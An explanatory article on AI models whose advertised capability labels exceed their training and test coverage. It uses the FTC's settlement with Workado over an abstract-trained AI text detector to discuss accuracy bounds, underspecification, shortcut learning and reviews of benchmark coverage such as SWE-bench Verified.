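# When a model's capability label claims more than its training data covered

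## An AI text detector trained only on research abstracts

Developers and sellers give AI models short names that describe what the models are supposed to do, such as "AI text detector" or "safety classifier". Such a name usually covers many kinds of input, but the model's training data may include only one of them. Nobody then knows whether the model works on the others without testing it, and a buyer who sees only the name has little reason to ask. The problem occurs in commercial products, in benchmarks (the standard tests researchers use to score models), and in the training developers use to try to make AI systems safe.

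In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a consumer protection case with Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI. Workado had advertised a tool as 98% accurate at telling human writing from AI writing, but its model had been trained only on research abstracts.

### The product and the model inside it

Workado called the tool the "AI Content Detector". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company had offered it online since at least November 2022, with limited free use, and from September 2023 to August 2024 it also sold unlimited use for $49 a month. Users pasted in text, and the tool highlighted the sentences in red, orange or green, with red meaning probably machine-written. Workado aimed the tool at marketers, advertisers, students and other writers. It pitched the tool partly to people who had used an AI program to write their copy and wanted to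 find the sentences that revealed this.

In October 2023, Workado claimed on its website that its AI text detector was 98.3% accurate. It said the tool could recognise writing from OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, and Google's chatbot at the time, Bard. It also said the detector had been trained on a large body of blog posts, essays, Wikipedia entries and articles.

Workado got the model for free from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Nicolai Thorer Sivesind and Andreas Bentzen Winje, two students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, had made it for a bachelor's thesis on detecting machine-written text in academia. They named it "RoBERTa-academic-detector", and Workado gave it a broader name.

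The students adapted RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook researchers released in 2019, by the usual method of fine-tuning. A language model is first pretrained on an enormous amount of general text, from which it learns to predict missing words. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a much smaller set of examples of one task. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* (Sivesind and Winje, 2023) reports that the academic detector was fine-tuned on 20,000 examples. According to the FTC, humans had written half of the abstracts and ChatGPT the other half. The students used no blog posts or Wikipedia entries for this model, and no text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4.

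RoBERTa processed Wikipedia during pretraining, but that does little to support the advertisement, because a detector depends most on labelled examples. Pretraining text isn't labelled as human or machine-written, so a model can learn from it what an encyclopedia article looks like, but not how ChatGPT's version differs.

The students published 12 detectors by fine-tuning each of four base models on Wikipedia introductions, research abstracts, and a mixture of the two. The RoBERTa version of the mixed detector was trained on 15,000 Wikipedia examples and 10,000 abstracts, which is at least closer to what Workado advertised. The academic detector's origins were also easy to find. *roberta-academic-detector* (andreas122001, 2023) lists a collection of paper abstracts among the model's datasets, and the page's edit history goes back to May 2023, months before the October advertisement.

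### Two figures for the same weakness

On abstracts the detector was very good. Sivesind and Winje reported 98.2% accuracy, accuracy being the share of all texts that a model sorts correctly, and found that it caught 99.7% of the abstracts ChatGPT had written. The FTC traced Workado's 98.3% to the students' results on academic text. (Where the extra tenth of a point came from is unclear.)

The students also tested the detector on non-academic text and posted the results. Its best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written texts was 74.5%. It recognised 53.2% of the AI-written non-academic texts.

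These two numbers are easy to confuse. The 74.5% is accuracy, the share of all texts, human and machine, that the detector classified correctly. The 53.2% is recall, the share of machine-written texts that it caught, so wrongly flagging human authors doesn't affect it. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and machine texts, the detector must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly. Outside academia, it flagged too few texts. If essays resemble the texts in the test, a teacher relying on the detector would seldom have accused an honest student but would have missed nearly half of the machine-written essays.

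The FTC itself blurred the distinction between accuracy and detection rate. Its April 2025 press release gave 53% as the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", and the head of its consumer protection bureau, Chris Mufarrige, said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". But a coin toss would also have wrongly flagged half of the human writing. The complaint is more careful, applying the comparison to a user who submits only AI-written marketing copy, for whom accuracy and detection rate are the same. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) also ties the 53% to AI-generated non-academic text. The press release credits the figure to "independent testing", although the testers were the model's own developers and were independent only of Workado. The advertisement was still wrong, since 74.5% is far below 98.3%. But anyone who repeats the 53%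 as an accuracy rate makes Workado's mistake on a smaller scale, by giving the number too broad a label.

### What the settlement established

An FTC complaint is an accusation, which the agency issues when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no judge ruled on them. The students' own page supports several of the allegations, including those about the training data and the near-perfect score on abstracts. The 74.5% and 53.2% figures do not appear on that page, so this report relies on the FTC's account for them.

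The FTC's complaint contains a single count, which alleges that the 98% accuracy claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. The FTC described the mismatch between the advertised and actual training data as background, but did not charge the statement about blog posts and Wikipedia as a separate violation.

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025 and in force for at least 20 years, bars Workado from making claims about how well any of its AI detection products work unless it holds reliable evidence at the time of each claim. The evidence must be sufficient and timely, so an older test might still qualify, although CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* interprets the order as requiring Workado to repeat the tests before every public claim. Workado must also email its subscribers about the settlement and file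 compliance reports. The order includes no fine, but the FTC said a later violation could bring a penalty of up to $53,088.

The record-keeping rules are the most relevant to training data. For any test it relies on, Workado must keep documents showing where the test data came from and how its processing compared with that of the training data. It must also keep any documents it has on preventing overlap between the two sets, and its reasons for thinking the test data suits the expected uses. If Workado had done this in 2023, it would have had to explain in writing why research abstracts were suitable test data for a detector used on marketing copy.

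Outsiders may never see those documents. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a privacy group, asked the FTC to require independent testing, arguing that ordinary customers cannot check such claims themselves. The agency declined, replying that the evidence Workado must hold "can include independent testing" and that the order already dealt with the conduct at issue. In May 2025 the agency had also described a provision that would require Workado to post a statement of its evidence online. The final order omits that provision, although one of its definitions still refers to it by title.

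### The basic terms

"AI Content Detector" is a *capability label*, the name or phrase under which someone advertises, publishes or scores a model's ability. The *claimed task* is the full range of inputs and conditions that a reasonable reader takes the label to include. Here it clearly includes blog posts, marketing copy and student essays from any of the programs that Workado named. Whether it includes text in other languages is less certain. The students tagged their model as English-only on Hugging Face, but the advertisements that the FTC quoted don't mention language. Given how broad the advertising was, a customer with Spanish copy would probably have been right to think the tool covered it, but people could reasonably disagree, and some disputes about labels depend on this kind of judgement.

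A *subtype* is one distinguishable part of the claimed task, such as a language, a type of text or an input format. Subtypes can combine. For example, a product page written by Claude differs from a ChatGPT abstract in both the type of text and the program that wrote it, and a detector could handle one change and fail on the other.

*Training coverage* means which subtypes the training data contains and what share of the data each makes up. The academic detector's labelled data was all abstracts, while the mixed detector's was 60% Wikipedia introductions and 40% abstracts. A *coverage gap* is a subtype that belongs to the claimed task but is absent from the training data or rare in it. Workado's product had several, including blog posts and anything written by Bard.

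*Data provenance* is the record of where training data came from, how people selected and labelled it, and what it contains. Readers could see the gap between this model's label and its training data from the students' public page, without running any tests.

The training record alone could not show how well the detector would perform on non-academic text. The result could have been anything from a modest drop to complete failure. Models sometimes do well on subtypes missing from the relevant training data, which is called *transfer*, so a coverage gap is a reason to test for it. The academic detector transferred poorly, though it did better than chance on non-academic text.

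### Claim, training, test and use

In a case like this, the seller's claims, the training data, the tests, and the users' submissions can each cover different kinds of text.

| | Kind of text | Programs that wrote the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Text in general, with blog posts, essays and Wikipedia named as training data | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard "and more" |
| Training | Research abstracts | ChatGPT |
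| Test | Abstracts, non-academic text and a mixture, all by the students; nothing by Workado | ChatGPT for the abstracts; not specified for the rest |
| Use | Mostly marketing copy and other plain-language writing | Whichever program the customer had used |

The gap could be measured only because the students tested the detector on kinds of text that weren't in its training data. Workado used the result for abstracts, ignored the others, and ran no tests of its own on the text its customers typically submitted. The 53.2% figure is only a proxy for performance on that text. It comes from a test on "non-academic" text, which may well have been encyclopedia prose, since the students' other main dataset consisted of Wikipedia introductions. The FTC reasonably inferred that the tool would do about as badly on advertising copy, but the complaint contains no measurement of this.

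Detectors have improved since, but they can still do well on one kind of text and poorly on another. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) describes detectors as routinely facing writing styles and AI programs that differ from those in their training data, so a high score on familiar text can mislead. It reports results separately for each type of text and each generating program, because a single overall score can hide where a detector fails. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), Shen, Wang and colleagues used RoBERTa, the same base model the Norwegian students used. They found that a plain fine-tuned version matched or beat specialised detectors on several of the benchmarks built around those detectors, but got sharply worse when the topic area or the generating program changed. Adding more data of the original kind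 did not close the gap.

Shen and colleagues found that a detector could confidently label human writing from unfamiliar areas as machine-written, whereas the detector that Workado sold seems mainly to have mistaken machine writing for human writing. A buyer who knows that a detector has a coverage gap therefore still doesn't know which of these errors to expect, and the difference matters a great deal to a student accused of cheating.

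### Problems that resemble a coverage gap

If the FTC is right, Workado's statement about its training data was false, but that is a separate fault from the gap in the data's coverage. If the company had written "trained on research abstracts" on its home page, the statement would have been true, and the detector would have missed just as many machine-written blog posts. A company can also misdescribe the data behind a model whose coverage is excellent. Correcting the advertisement fixes the false statement, but addressing the gap takes new training data, a narrower label, or a test showing that the model works on other kinds of text.

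Leakage is a different fault, in which texts from the test, or their answers, get into the training data and the model can score well by memorising them. It makes a score untrustworthy even for the kind of text the test covers. The FTC stated that the students kept their training data out of their tests, so there is no sign of leakage here. The 98.2% looks like a fair measure of how the detector handles research abstracts, but it was the wrong figure to use in advertising a tool for marketers.

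Models also make mistakes on cases that their training covered. The academic detector got 1.8% of abstracts wrong after training on thousands of them, which is ordinary error, but ordinary error can be large. The students' mixed RoBERTa detector had 10,000 abstracts in its training data, yet Sivesind and Winje reported an F1 score of only 82.9% for it on abstracts, compared with 98.2% for the academic detector. (F1 combines the share of machine texts caught with the share of flagged texts that really were machine-written.) The mixed detector also scored 99.3% on the mixture, which is hard to explain alongside the low score on abstracts unless the mixture contained very few of them. Either way, a lack of abstracts in the training data can't explain the low score. A reviewer who finds a model failing on some subtype has to check the training record before calling the failure a coverage gap.

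### Labels on safety systems

A text detector is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A *safety classifier*, or guardrail model, sorts prompts, responses or an AI agent's actions into safe and unsafe. Its training data can lack a kind of harm, just as the academic detector's training data lacked blog posts. *Refusal training* teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. It is part of post-training, the refinement that follows a model's main training. Improvements in AI capabilities increasingly depend on post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

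Many models now also act through software using *tool calls*, structured commands that can, for example, send an email rather than just draft it. "Refuses harmful requests" is also a capability label. Most readers would assume it covers harmful requests the model could carry out with a tool call, whether or not the refusal training included such examples.

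## Why narrow training data leaves a broad claim unsettled

A model's accuracy on a claimed task depends on how well it handles each subtype and on how much of its use each subtype makes up. Suppose a detector's customers submit 60% blog posts and 40% essays, and it sorts 90% of the posts and 70% of the essays correctly. Its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70%, or 82%. In general,

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … = Σ wᵢaᵢ

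where A is accuracy on the whole claimed task, aᵢ is accuracy on subtype i, and wᵢ is that subtype's share of use. The shares add up to 1. They also differ between customers. For a teacher who checks only essays, the essay share is 1 and the other accuracies don't matter, so a single advertised figure is at best an average over everyone who uses the product.

### What one tested subtype can establish

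Now suppose that a developer has tested the model only on subtypes that make up a share p of use, and measured an accuracy of a. Call the unknown accuracy on everything else u. Then A = pa + (1 − p)u. Since u can't be below 0 or above 1,

pa ≤ A ≤ pa + (1 − p).

The distance between the two ends is 1 − p, the untested share of use.

If research abstracts made up 10% of what customers submitted to Workado's detector, and the advertised 98.3% accuracy held for them, overall accuracy could be anything from 9.8% to 99.8%. If the students' best result on non-academic text, 74.5%, held for the other 90%, the overall figure would be about 76.9%. The 10% is an assumption, because the FTC's complaint doesn't give the actual share, though Workado's pitch to marketers suggests it was small.

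Economists use the same arithmetic for surveys that some people don't answer. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, set it out for any outcome measured from 0 to 1, with nonrespondents taking the place of the untested subtypes. The results are usually called "worst case bounds" because they give the widest range consistent with the data when nobody assumes anything about the missing part (*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, 2020). A bigger sample of the same kind doesn't narrow them. Testing another 100,000 abstracts would give a more precise estimate of a but no information about u. Learning about u requires a different kind of data or an assumption.

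A seller who quotes one score for all text is assuming that u equals a, usually without saying so. Survey researchers call the equivalent assumption "missing at random", and it is well founded when the unobserved cases were left out by chance. But developers rarely choose their test data at random, and tend to use what they can get. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls extending results on untenable assumptions "wishful extrapolation" and gives a general rule that conclusions get less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

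A weaker assumption is that accuracy on other text is at most 10 points lower than on abstracts, which would put the detector's overall accuracy at 89.3% or more. For this detector that would have been wrong, since the drop was nearly 24 points. Another assumption is only that a two-way classifier does no worse than a coin toss on unfamiliar text, which raises the lower bound from 9.8% to 54.8%. This can also fail, because a detector that labels everything unfamiliar as human gets every example wrong in a subtype that is entirely machine-written.

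The range from 9.8% to 99.8% is wide because the test covered so little, and quoting a single number instead doesn't change that. A buyer may still feel that such a wide range is useless. The statistician William Cochran helped to propose a related worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but according to Manski, he later thought the resulting errors were too large to be useful.

The bounds also make a broad claim much easier to refute than to establish. If a detector is 98.3% accurate on the tested part of its use and nothing is assumed about the rest, the tests would have to cover 99.7% of use to establish an overall accuracy of 98%. But if the detector gets 74.5% of non-academic text right, and such text makes up more than about 8% of use, overall accuracy is below 98% even if it makes no mistakes on anything else. So a critic of Workado didn't need to know the exact shares, as long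 as the students' non-academic test text was reasonably like the customers'.

### Many rules fit the same data

The bounds treat the untested part as a complete unknown. Training on one subtype usually doesn't fix how a model behaves on the others, because many different rules fit the same training data. If it did, the bounds would be too cautious. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* when it can produce many models that do equally well on new data like the training data. Some of these models may work on other kinds of data and others may not. Which one a developer gets can depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training.

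The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a textbook model of an epidemic with two unknowns: β, the daily rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. Infections initially grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. A β of 0.4 with five infectious days gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.3 with ten infectious days. The two epidemics start out looking the same, but about 15% of the population is infectious at the peak of the first and about 30% at the peak of the second. In their simulations, models with identical fits to the early data predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

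Language models can diverge in the same way. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times on one dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the random batching of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the dataset's own development set, which is used to check models while they are being developed. But accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor," where the second doesn't follow from the first.

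The worst run scored far below chance. The right answer to every swapped pair is "no", so a model that answers "yes" whenever the two sentences share their words gets all of them wrong. A follow-up, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), broadly describes the more successful runs as using grammar and the failing ones as using something close to an unordered list of words. Ordinary scores would have been almost no help in choosing among the 100 runs.

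D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect when the training data lacked pictures from one type of camera. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random start of the fine-tuning. The models differed more from one another on pictures from the missing camera type than on the standard test. The new-camera test had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but the researchers checked and found that its small size probably didn't explain the difference.

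Choosing the model that scores highest on data like its training data may not help much either. In the same paper, researchers built 1,000 versions of a genetic predictor of eye pressure using data from mostly British volunteers. A version's rank on British test data barely predicted its rank on the group the paper labels "non-British" (the correlation was 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

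### Cues that work only in the training data

A model sometimes relies on a cue that predicts the right answer in its training data but not in general. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this *shortcut learning*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer indicated the answer, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. More tests on similar pictures could not have shown which of these rules the network had learned.

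They also describe a classifier that seemed able to find pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. A text detector could rely on a similarly unhelpful cue. If ChatGPT's abstracts happened to be shorter than the human ones, the detector could classify many of them correctly by length alone, but length would be useless for classifying blog posts.

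Shortcuts and underspecification overlap, but a shortcut can also arise when training isn't underspecified. Some cues improve the score on the training data, so the best-scoring model has to use them. One skin cancer classifier relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots, and retraining it on the same pictures would probably have produced the same fault each time. When training is underspecified, several rules score equally well, and retrained copies tend to disagree outside the training data. A developer who has the resources to retrain a model may therefore detect underspecification by comparing copies, but copies that agree may all rely on the same shortcut.

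Adding more data of the same kind doesn't reliably fix the problem. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts, and Shen and colleagues found that adding such data didn't fix failing text detectors.

### Tests that are narrower than their names

Developers commonly split one collection of data at random into a training part and a test part. The test is then as narrow as the training, so a good score can't show whether the model works beyond the range of its training data. Samuel Messick describes a related problem with psychological tests in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He calls it *construct underrepresentation*, which means that a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct, the ability or trait it is meant to measure. An arithmetic exam made up entirely of addition has this fault, and so does a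 test on abstracts if someone reports the result as accuracy at detecting AI text.

Exams can also contain clues in their wording or format that let people answer correctly without the ability in question, which Messick calls "construct-irrelevant easiness". The position of the stars and moons is such a clue. One test can have both faults, which makes a high score doubly hard to interpret.

For Messick, validity belongs to the meaning that people give a score, not to the test itself. In the Workado case, the students' 98.2% is a sound measure of how well the detector handles research abstracts but a poor measure of how well it detects AI text in general. Messick also wanted test tasks to represent a field according to their importance, judged partly by what people do in practice. The weights wᵢ stand for something close to that importance.

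Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, borrow Schlangen's distinction between defining a task by describing it and defining it by pointing to a dataset of inputs and correct outputs. Machine learning researchers tend to define tasks by dataset. A capability label is a description, so the buyer has a description of the task, while the developer may have worked from a dataset.

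### From narrow data to an overstated label

It is easy to go straight from "the training data was narrow" to "the label is overstated". Written out in full, the argument needs several more steps:

1. A reasonable reader takes the label to mean that the model performs at a certain level across the claimed task.
2. The training data covers only some subtypes of that task.
3. Good performance on those subtypes doesn't guarantee good performance on the missing ones.
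4. Nobody has other evidence that the model reaches the claimed level on the missing subtypes.
5. So the claim lacks support.
6. The model does in fact perform worse on the missing subtypes, and they make up enough of its use to pull it below the claimed level.
7. So the claim is false.

Readers may interpret the label differently, and a seller can avoid that argument by choosing a narrower label. The training record, if available, shows what the data covered. The BERT and retina experiments support the premise that success on familiar data does not guarantee success on unfamiliar data. Showing that performance actually falls on unfamiliar data requires evidence beyond the training record.

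A serious objection is that models often transfer to data unlike what they were trained on. Some of the BERT runs coped fairly well with swapped sentences. D'Amour and colleagues compared a standard image classifier with a larger one that had first trained on a far bigger collection of pictures. The larger model led by about 10 points on ordinary test images (86.2% against 75.9%), 36 points on heavily pixelated images (55.5% against 19.7%), and 26 points on photographs of objects in varied settings and positions (52.0% against 25.9%). Judging the larger model by the smaller one's failures would have been much too pessimistic. These models are now old, and a reviewer who assumes that every coverage gap means failure will often be wrong.

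But transfer is often partial. The larger model still lost about 31 points on the pixelated images, and its retrained copies still varied more on them than on ordinary ones. Partial transfer is most likely to make a claim false when the claim gives a high, precise figure. If tests cover 10% of use and the model scores 98.3% on them, a claim of 98% accuracy overall requires about 98% on everything else too, so the model has to transfer almost perfectly. A claim that it is right more than half the time requires only about 45% on the rest.

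The objection doesn't overturn the conclusion that a claim lacks support, since that conclusion requires only that performance might be lower. Supporting a claim doesn't require a direct test of every subtype of text, which would be impossible because no test includes next month's blog posts. Support comes in degrees and can come from several sources. Messick required a compelling argument from the available evidence but didn't insist on any one form of evidence. If similar models trained on abstracts had repeatedly worked on essays too, that would count in a seller's favour. But researchers have seen text detectors perform worse when the topic or the generating program changes, which counts against the seller.

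### Unsupported claims and false ones

US advertising law treats false claims and unsupported claims as separate faults. In its Pfizer decision of 1972, the FTC warned that an advertising claim made without a reasonable basis would break the law "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true", as quoted in *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review article. The FTC (1984) reaffirmed the rule in a policy statement. An advertiser must have its evidence before it publishes the claim, and later favourable results don't excuse it, although the agency may choose not to pursue a claim that turns out to be true. The timing of the evidence doesn't matter when the charge is that the claim is false.

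The evidence needed for a reasonable basis varies. The FTC considers, among other things, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field think is enough. An advertiser that cites tests must have at least the support it advertises. Companies also need evidence for any claim a reasonable reader could take their advertisements to imply, and such a claim is similar to a claimed task.

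The FTC's complaint against Workado alleged that the company's claim was false or unsupported, and either fault would have been enough. Lack of support was easier to show, because the company had run no tests of its own. Showing that the claim was false required the students' 74.5% figure and a mild assumption about the product's use.

The distinction between an unsupported claim and a false one is also useful outside the law. An unsupported claim may be true, and a good test can show that it is without any change to the model. If the claim is false, someone has to improve the model or change the label. A reviewer who calls the label false after reading only the training record is also going beyond the evidence.

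### When the training data is much of the web

The argument so far depends on knowing which subtypes the training data contains. This is easy for a detector fine-tuned on 20,000 abstracts. But a large language model first trains on much of the public web, which includes nearly every kind of text, so it's hard even to say what coverage means.

It can be hard to decide what counts as an example. A model may have seen millions of blog posts, as RoBERTa saw Wikipedia, but no labelled examples of the detection task, or it may have seen articles on how to spot machine writing, which could help somewhat. Even a rare subtype can have many examples, since one found in one document in a million would appear in a thousand documents in a collection of a billion. The stage of training matters too, because the data for refusal training can be narrow even when the pretraining data was broad.

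Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarks as Microscopes* that researchers now often test language models on tasks for which nobody deliberately trained them, and that many treat success as stronger evidence of general ability than success after fine-tuning. But pretraining collections are too large for anyone to know in full, and they may contain the answers or something very similar. They observe that a scholar and an answer key both get 100% on the exam. Apparent transfer to a new task may therefore reflect training data that nobody realized covered it. A gap in the fine-tuning data can also turn out to be harmless because pretraining had already filled it.

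The bounds on accuracy still hold for such a model, because p is the share of use that someone has tested, regardless of the training data. Saxon and colleagues therefore want developers who are deciding whether to deploy a model to test specific tasks instead of trying to measure general ability. They recommend tasks whose limits an expert can spell out, and newly generated examples that the model can't have memorised. For an airline's customer service bot, this could mean going through the company's policy line by line and trying to get the bot to break it.

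## Reviews of what broadly named benchmarks contain

Developers often support a broad label with a score on a benchmark that has an equally broad name. Anyone can check what such a benchmark covers by reading its questions or the paper that introduced it, without running a model. Researchers have done this for single benchmarks and for hundreds at once.

### The museum of everything

In an early general criticism of broad benchmarks, Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that a benchmark for "language understanding" is a finite collection that somebody put together, so it can't stand for the general ability. They compared such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book, from which their paper takes its title. Grover visits the museum, which claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. It has a room for carrots and a room for things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything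 Else" leads outside.

In the 2011 version of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India, although ImageNet's creators described its coverage of the image world as the most comprehensive and diverse available. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of language tasks. Its designers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and cut them to eight or nine tasks, partly on grounds such as licensing and file formats. All the tasks were in English, and none covered pragmatics, the way context changes what people mean.

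The argument is too strong if taken literally, because a finite test can support a broad claim. A poll of a thousand voters, for example, can represent a country if the pollster draws them at random. GLUE's designers, however, had no list of all language tasks to draw from, and they didn't map out the skills that understanding requires before picking tasks. Raji and colleagues accepted that GLUE can show whether a model copes with the tasks it includes. They thought adding more tasks wouldn't help, and wanted benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks instead. They had only two main examples, so they couldn't say how common the problem was.

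### How 445 benchmarks chose their questions

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers, drawn from 46,114 published at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models left 2,189. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that were off the subject, presented no benchmark results or needed audio or video, which left 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

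One reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark was said to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the paper's conclusions. A second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories. The team repeated the review for 46 randomly chosen papers, and agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is only moderate agreement, so the percentages are approximate.

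Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring. But the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested, as with "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition.

The figures on sampling bear most directly on coverage gaps. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 12.3% took all their questions from data that was easy to get (convenience sampling), and another 27.0% took some of them that way. The total is 39.3%, although the paper's recommendations mention only the 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger ones. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and even that doesn't help much if the pool of questions is narrow.

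Only 16.0% of the reviewed benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers often can't tell whether one model's lead is due to chance. About half (53.4%) came with evidence that they measure what they are supposed to.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who design benchmarks:

1. Define the ability precisely, state what the benchmark leaves out, and measure the ability's parts separately.
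2. Keep unrelated skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task, and check their quality.
4. When reusing an older dataset, explain its limitations and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Check for leakage, and hold some questions back.
6. Report sample sizes and uncertainty, and compare models statistically.
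7. Study the models' errors to see whether they reflect the ability in question or something else.
8. Justify the benchmark as a measure of that ability, including its relevance to real uses.

They applied the list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judged it generally valid as a test of school mathematics. They were less satisfied with using its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. A narrower label would address that objection without changing the questions.

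The reviewers mostly learned how authors said they had chosen their questions. A convenience sample may still cover its subject well, and checking this requires reading the questions. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which are very widely used.

### Counting concepts with a model's own features

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the slow work of reading thousands of questions by hand. Its method, first released in December 2025, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to a recognisable theme. Another language model labels each feature based on the text that activates it most.

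To measure coverage, the researchers feed a benchmark's questions through the model and record how strongly each feature responds. They average over the words in a question, so that long questions don't count for more, and then add up the questions. If S꜀ is the total for concept c and S̄ is the average total across all concepts, then

coverage of c = S꜀ / S̄

A value of 1 means the benchmark covers the concept as much as it covers the average concept. The researchers average these values over a group of benchmarks and call a concept missing if the result is practically zero.

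The researchers applied this method to ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and social bias, using the features of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. One of the best-covered concepts was English football, especially the Manchester clubs. All ten benchmarks lacked 314 concepts, about 1%, including regulatory compliance and "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". Individual benchmarks missed far more, but a mathematics test doesn't need to cover football, so the researchers had Google's Gemini pick out the missing concepts that belonged to each benchmark's subject. AGI Eval, a reasoning benchmark, lacked one labelled "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence".

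These lists point to possible gaps that still need checking. For the ten benchmarks, the method measures features only on the input text, so features for what an assistant does in its reply are unlikely to appear, which may account for some of the missing concepts about assistants. The labels can also mislead. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a DeepSeek model's features, the missing concepts included "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", although two of the ten benchmarks consist of mathematics problems. The method can't detect that a benchmark lacks a concept if the model has no feature for that concept.

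The evidence is most convincing for the gaps that the researchers checked by hand. Their method suggested that MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, had gaps in modern history. They then confirmed by keyword search and manual review that it has no questions on the Arab Spring or the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### SWE-bench Verified by the numbers

Bohacek and colleagues also found that compilation and computer security were among the least covered concepts in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark ("SWE" stands for software engineering). None of the 12 projects its tasks come from is a compiler or a security tool. The original benchmark appeared in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from GitHub. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version, after engineers had screened out unclear and unfair tasks.

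Each task gives the model a project's code from before a fix, along with the text of the issue that someone reported. The model has to change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. Some of these failed before the original fix, and others check that nothing else has broken. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, broke down the contents:

| | The 500 tasks |
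|---|---|
| Language | Python only |
| Source | 12 popular open-source projects; nearly half the tasks come from Django, a web framework, and over 80% from the five largest projects |
| Kind of work | 87% bug fixes, 9% feature requests, 4% reorganising existing code |
| Estimated time for an experienced engineer | 39% under 15 minutes, 52% from 15 minutes to an hour, 8% from one to four hours, three tasks longer |
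| Age | Half from 2020 or earlier |

SWE-bench Verified is a clear case of construct underrepresentation, because software engineers also design systems, work in languages other than Python and deal with vague requests in private code. Much of this gap comes from task selection. The original collectors kept only fixes that came with changes to a project's tests, which favours small, isolated bugs. The engineers who screened the tasks for OpenAI then removed the vague ones. Django supplied 850 of the original 2,294 tasks (37%), according to the research group Epoch AI, and the screening seems to have increased its share.

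*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. It also found that every leading model it checked could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, a sign of leakage. These problems are separate from coverage, since a new set of 500 Python bug fixes with perfect tests would solve both and still provide little evidence about a model's ability in the rest of software engineering.

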